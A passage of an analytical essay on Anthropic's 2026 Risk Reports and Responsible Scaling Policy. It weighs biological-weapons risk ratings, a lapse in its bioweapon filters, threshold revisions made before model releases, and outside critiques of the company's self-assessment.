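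Anthropic has therefore kept the if-then form for safeguards, but much less so for pausing development. It still promises to delay development in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. But those promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines by their ability to automate AI research, so a model could cross both biological thresholds without triggering a promise to delay it. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

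### The ratings of 2026

The February Risk Report, which justified its priorities partly by the scale of a possible attack, also rated the risk remaining after safeguards. Anthropic called the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and the risk from new ones "low", with "substantial uncertainty". It concluded that continuing to develop and release its models passed a "societal cost-benefit test". This is closer to reasoning from expected loss than the old promise was, but without numbers, others cannot repeat the calculation.

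In August Anthropic rated both risks low, again with substantial uncertainty about new weapons, according to a Benzinga story on Webull. It also revised its February rating for known weapons to "low" because for eleven months, until April 2026, its biological filters had not covered the platforms where outside contractors rate the models' answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, which the February report had not considered as a source of risk.

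Anthropic then searched the conversations with one of its models, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised the real risk, but that finding it is evidence that other undiscovered gaps are more likely to exist. The second point is a sensible reason to raise a rating. Ord and colleagues had made the same point about very low estimates, which are only as good as the arguments behind them.

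The August report also gives some probabilities for new weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary, lists them:

- a 1 to 10 percent chance that each threat actor attempts to develop such a weapon
- a 1 to 10 percent chance that an attempt succeeds
- a 5 to 20 percent chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident

Multiplying these together gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. The report's overall range is apparently 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what ten such actors would produce.

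This range is wide enough to change what a planner should do. Karnofsky cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the world $13.8 trillion in lost output, and Anthropic expects that the worst new weapons could do at least ten times as much damage as Covid-19. At 1 in 50 per decade, or about 1 in 500 a year, the expected loss from a $138 trillion disaster is $276 billion a year. At 1 in 20,000 per decade, it is about $690 million a year. These figures cover the whole danger, not just the part Anthropic's models add, so they are compatible with its "low" rating. But they show that a "low" rating gives little information about expected loss when the harm is enormous.

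Mowshowitz thinks even the high end is too low. He thinks a large country that believed an attempt could succeed would be more likely to make one than Anthropic does, and that the report underestimates accidental releases. Critics can at least change a number and recalculate the result, as they can with Righetti's model.

Anthropic's strongest models have stayed between the two thresholds. In June, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It later placed Mythos 5.1 in the same range.

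### Rules that change as models approach them

On May 26, 2026, about two weeks before it released Mythos 5, Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold. The Next Web reports that the old wording covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, while the new wording requires AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The August report says Anthropic's models may provide significant uplift to such attackers but don't meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, then, Anthropic might well have had to say its models had crossed the threshold.

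In an earlier case, Anthropic narrowed the security standard on May 14, 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, according to its list of revisions (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic justified the change on grounds of likelihood, explaining that the attacks it worried about involved large numbers of people getting access to an unprotected model, and that the few employees who might be able to steal one didn't change the risk much.

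Both revisions may have been improvements. Anthropic says the new CB-2 wording better matches the danger it has in mind, and "significantly help" is vague, since a search engine could significantly help a well-funded team. Companies also learn what their thresholds mean mainly when a model gets close to one, so sensible revisions are most likely then. But self-serving revisions are also most likely at that point, and the purpose of deciding in advance was to settle the rule before anyone had a product to release.

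Mowshowitz no longer takes the thresholds literally. He expects a company to rewrite a threshold or otherwise get around it if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act as though a model had crossed it if the model is obviously dangerous but technically below it. He thinks Anthropic's and OpenAI's release decisions have seemed good so far. He accepts that companies must sometimes be able to relax a rule, because otherwise they could never risk making a strict one. But he wants them to need much better reasons for doing so, especially when a release is pending, and to tolerate some real disadvantages from rules they now think are mistaken.

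Williams and Freund worry that dropping the implied pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Still, they came to view the change more favorably than they had at first. Under the old rules, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. They also doubted that Anthropic would have paused. In their view, it is better for a company to say honestly what it will do than to make a promise it won't keep, and Anthropic did not weaken any safeguards already in place.

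That defense relies on the Risk Reports being trustworthy, and Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the part of the February report about AI that automates research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for that risk. METR did not review the biological ratings, but Anthropic itself later had to correct one of them. The policy requires an outside review only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, a label that depends on ability in AI research rather than biology. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an outside review, but had not done so for the August report.

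Mowshowitz also complains that nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" and "medium". Anthropic could fix this by attaching a range of probabilities to each word. It could also put numbers on its thresholds, as Karnofsky did when he suggested 10 percent. If a company later raised that figure to 20 percent, everyone could see how far it had relaxed the rule, which is much harder to tell when "significantly help" becomes "functionally substitute".
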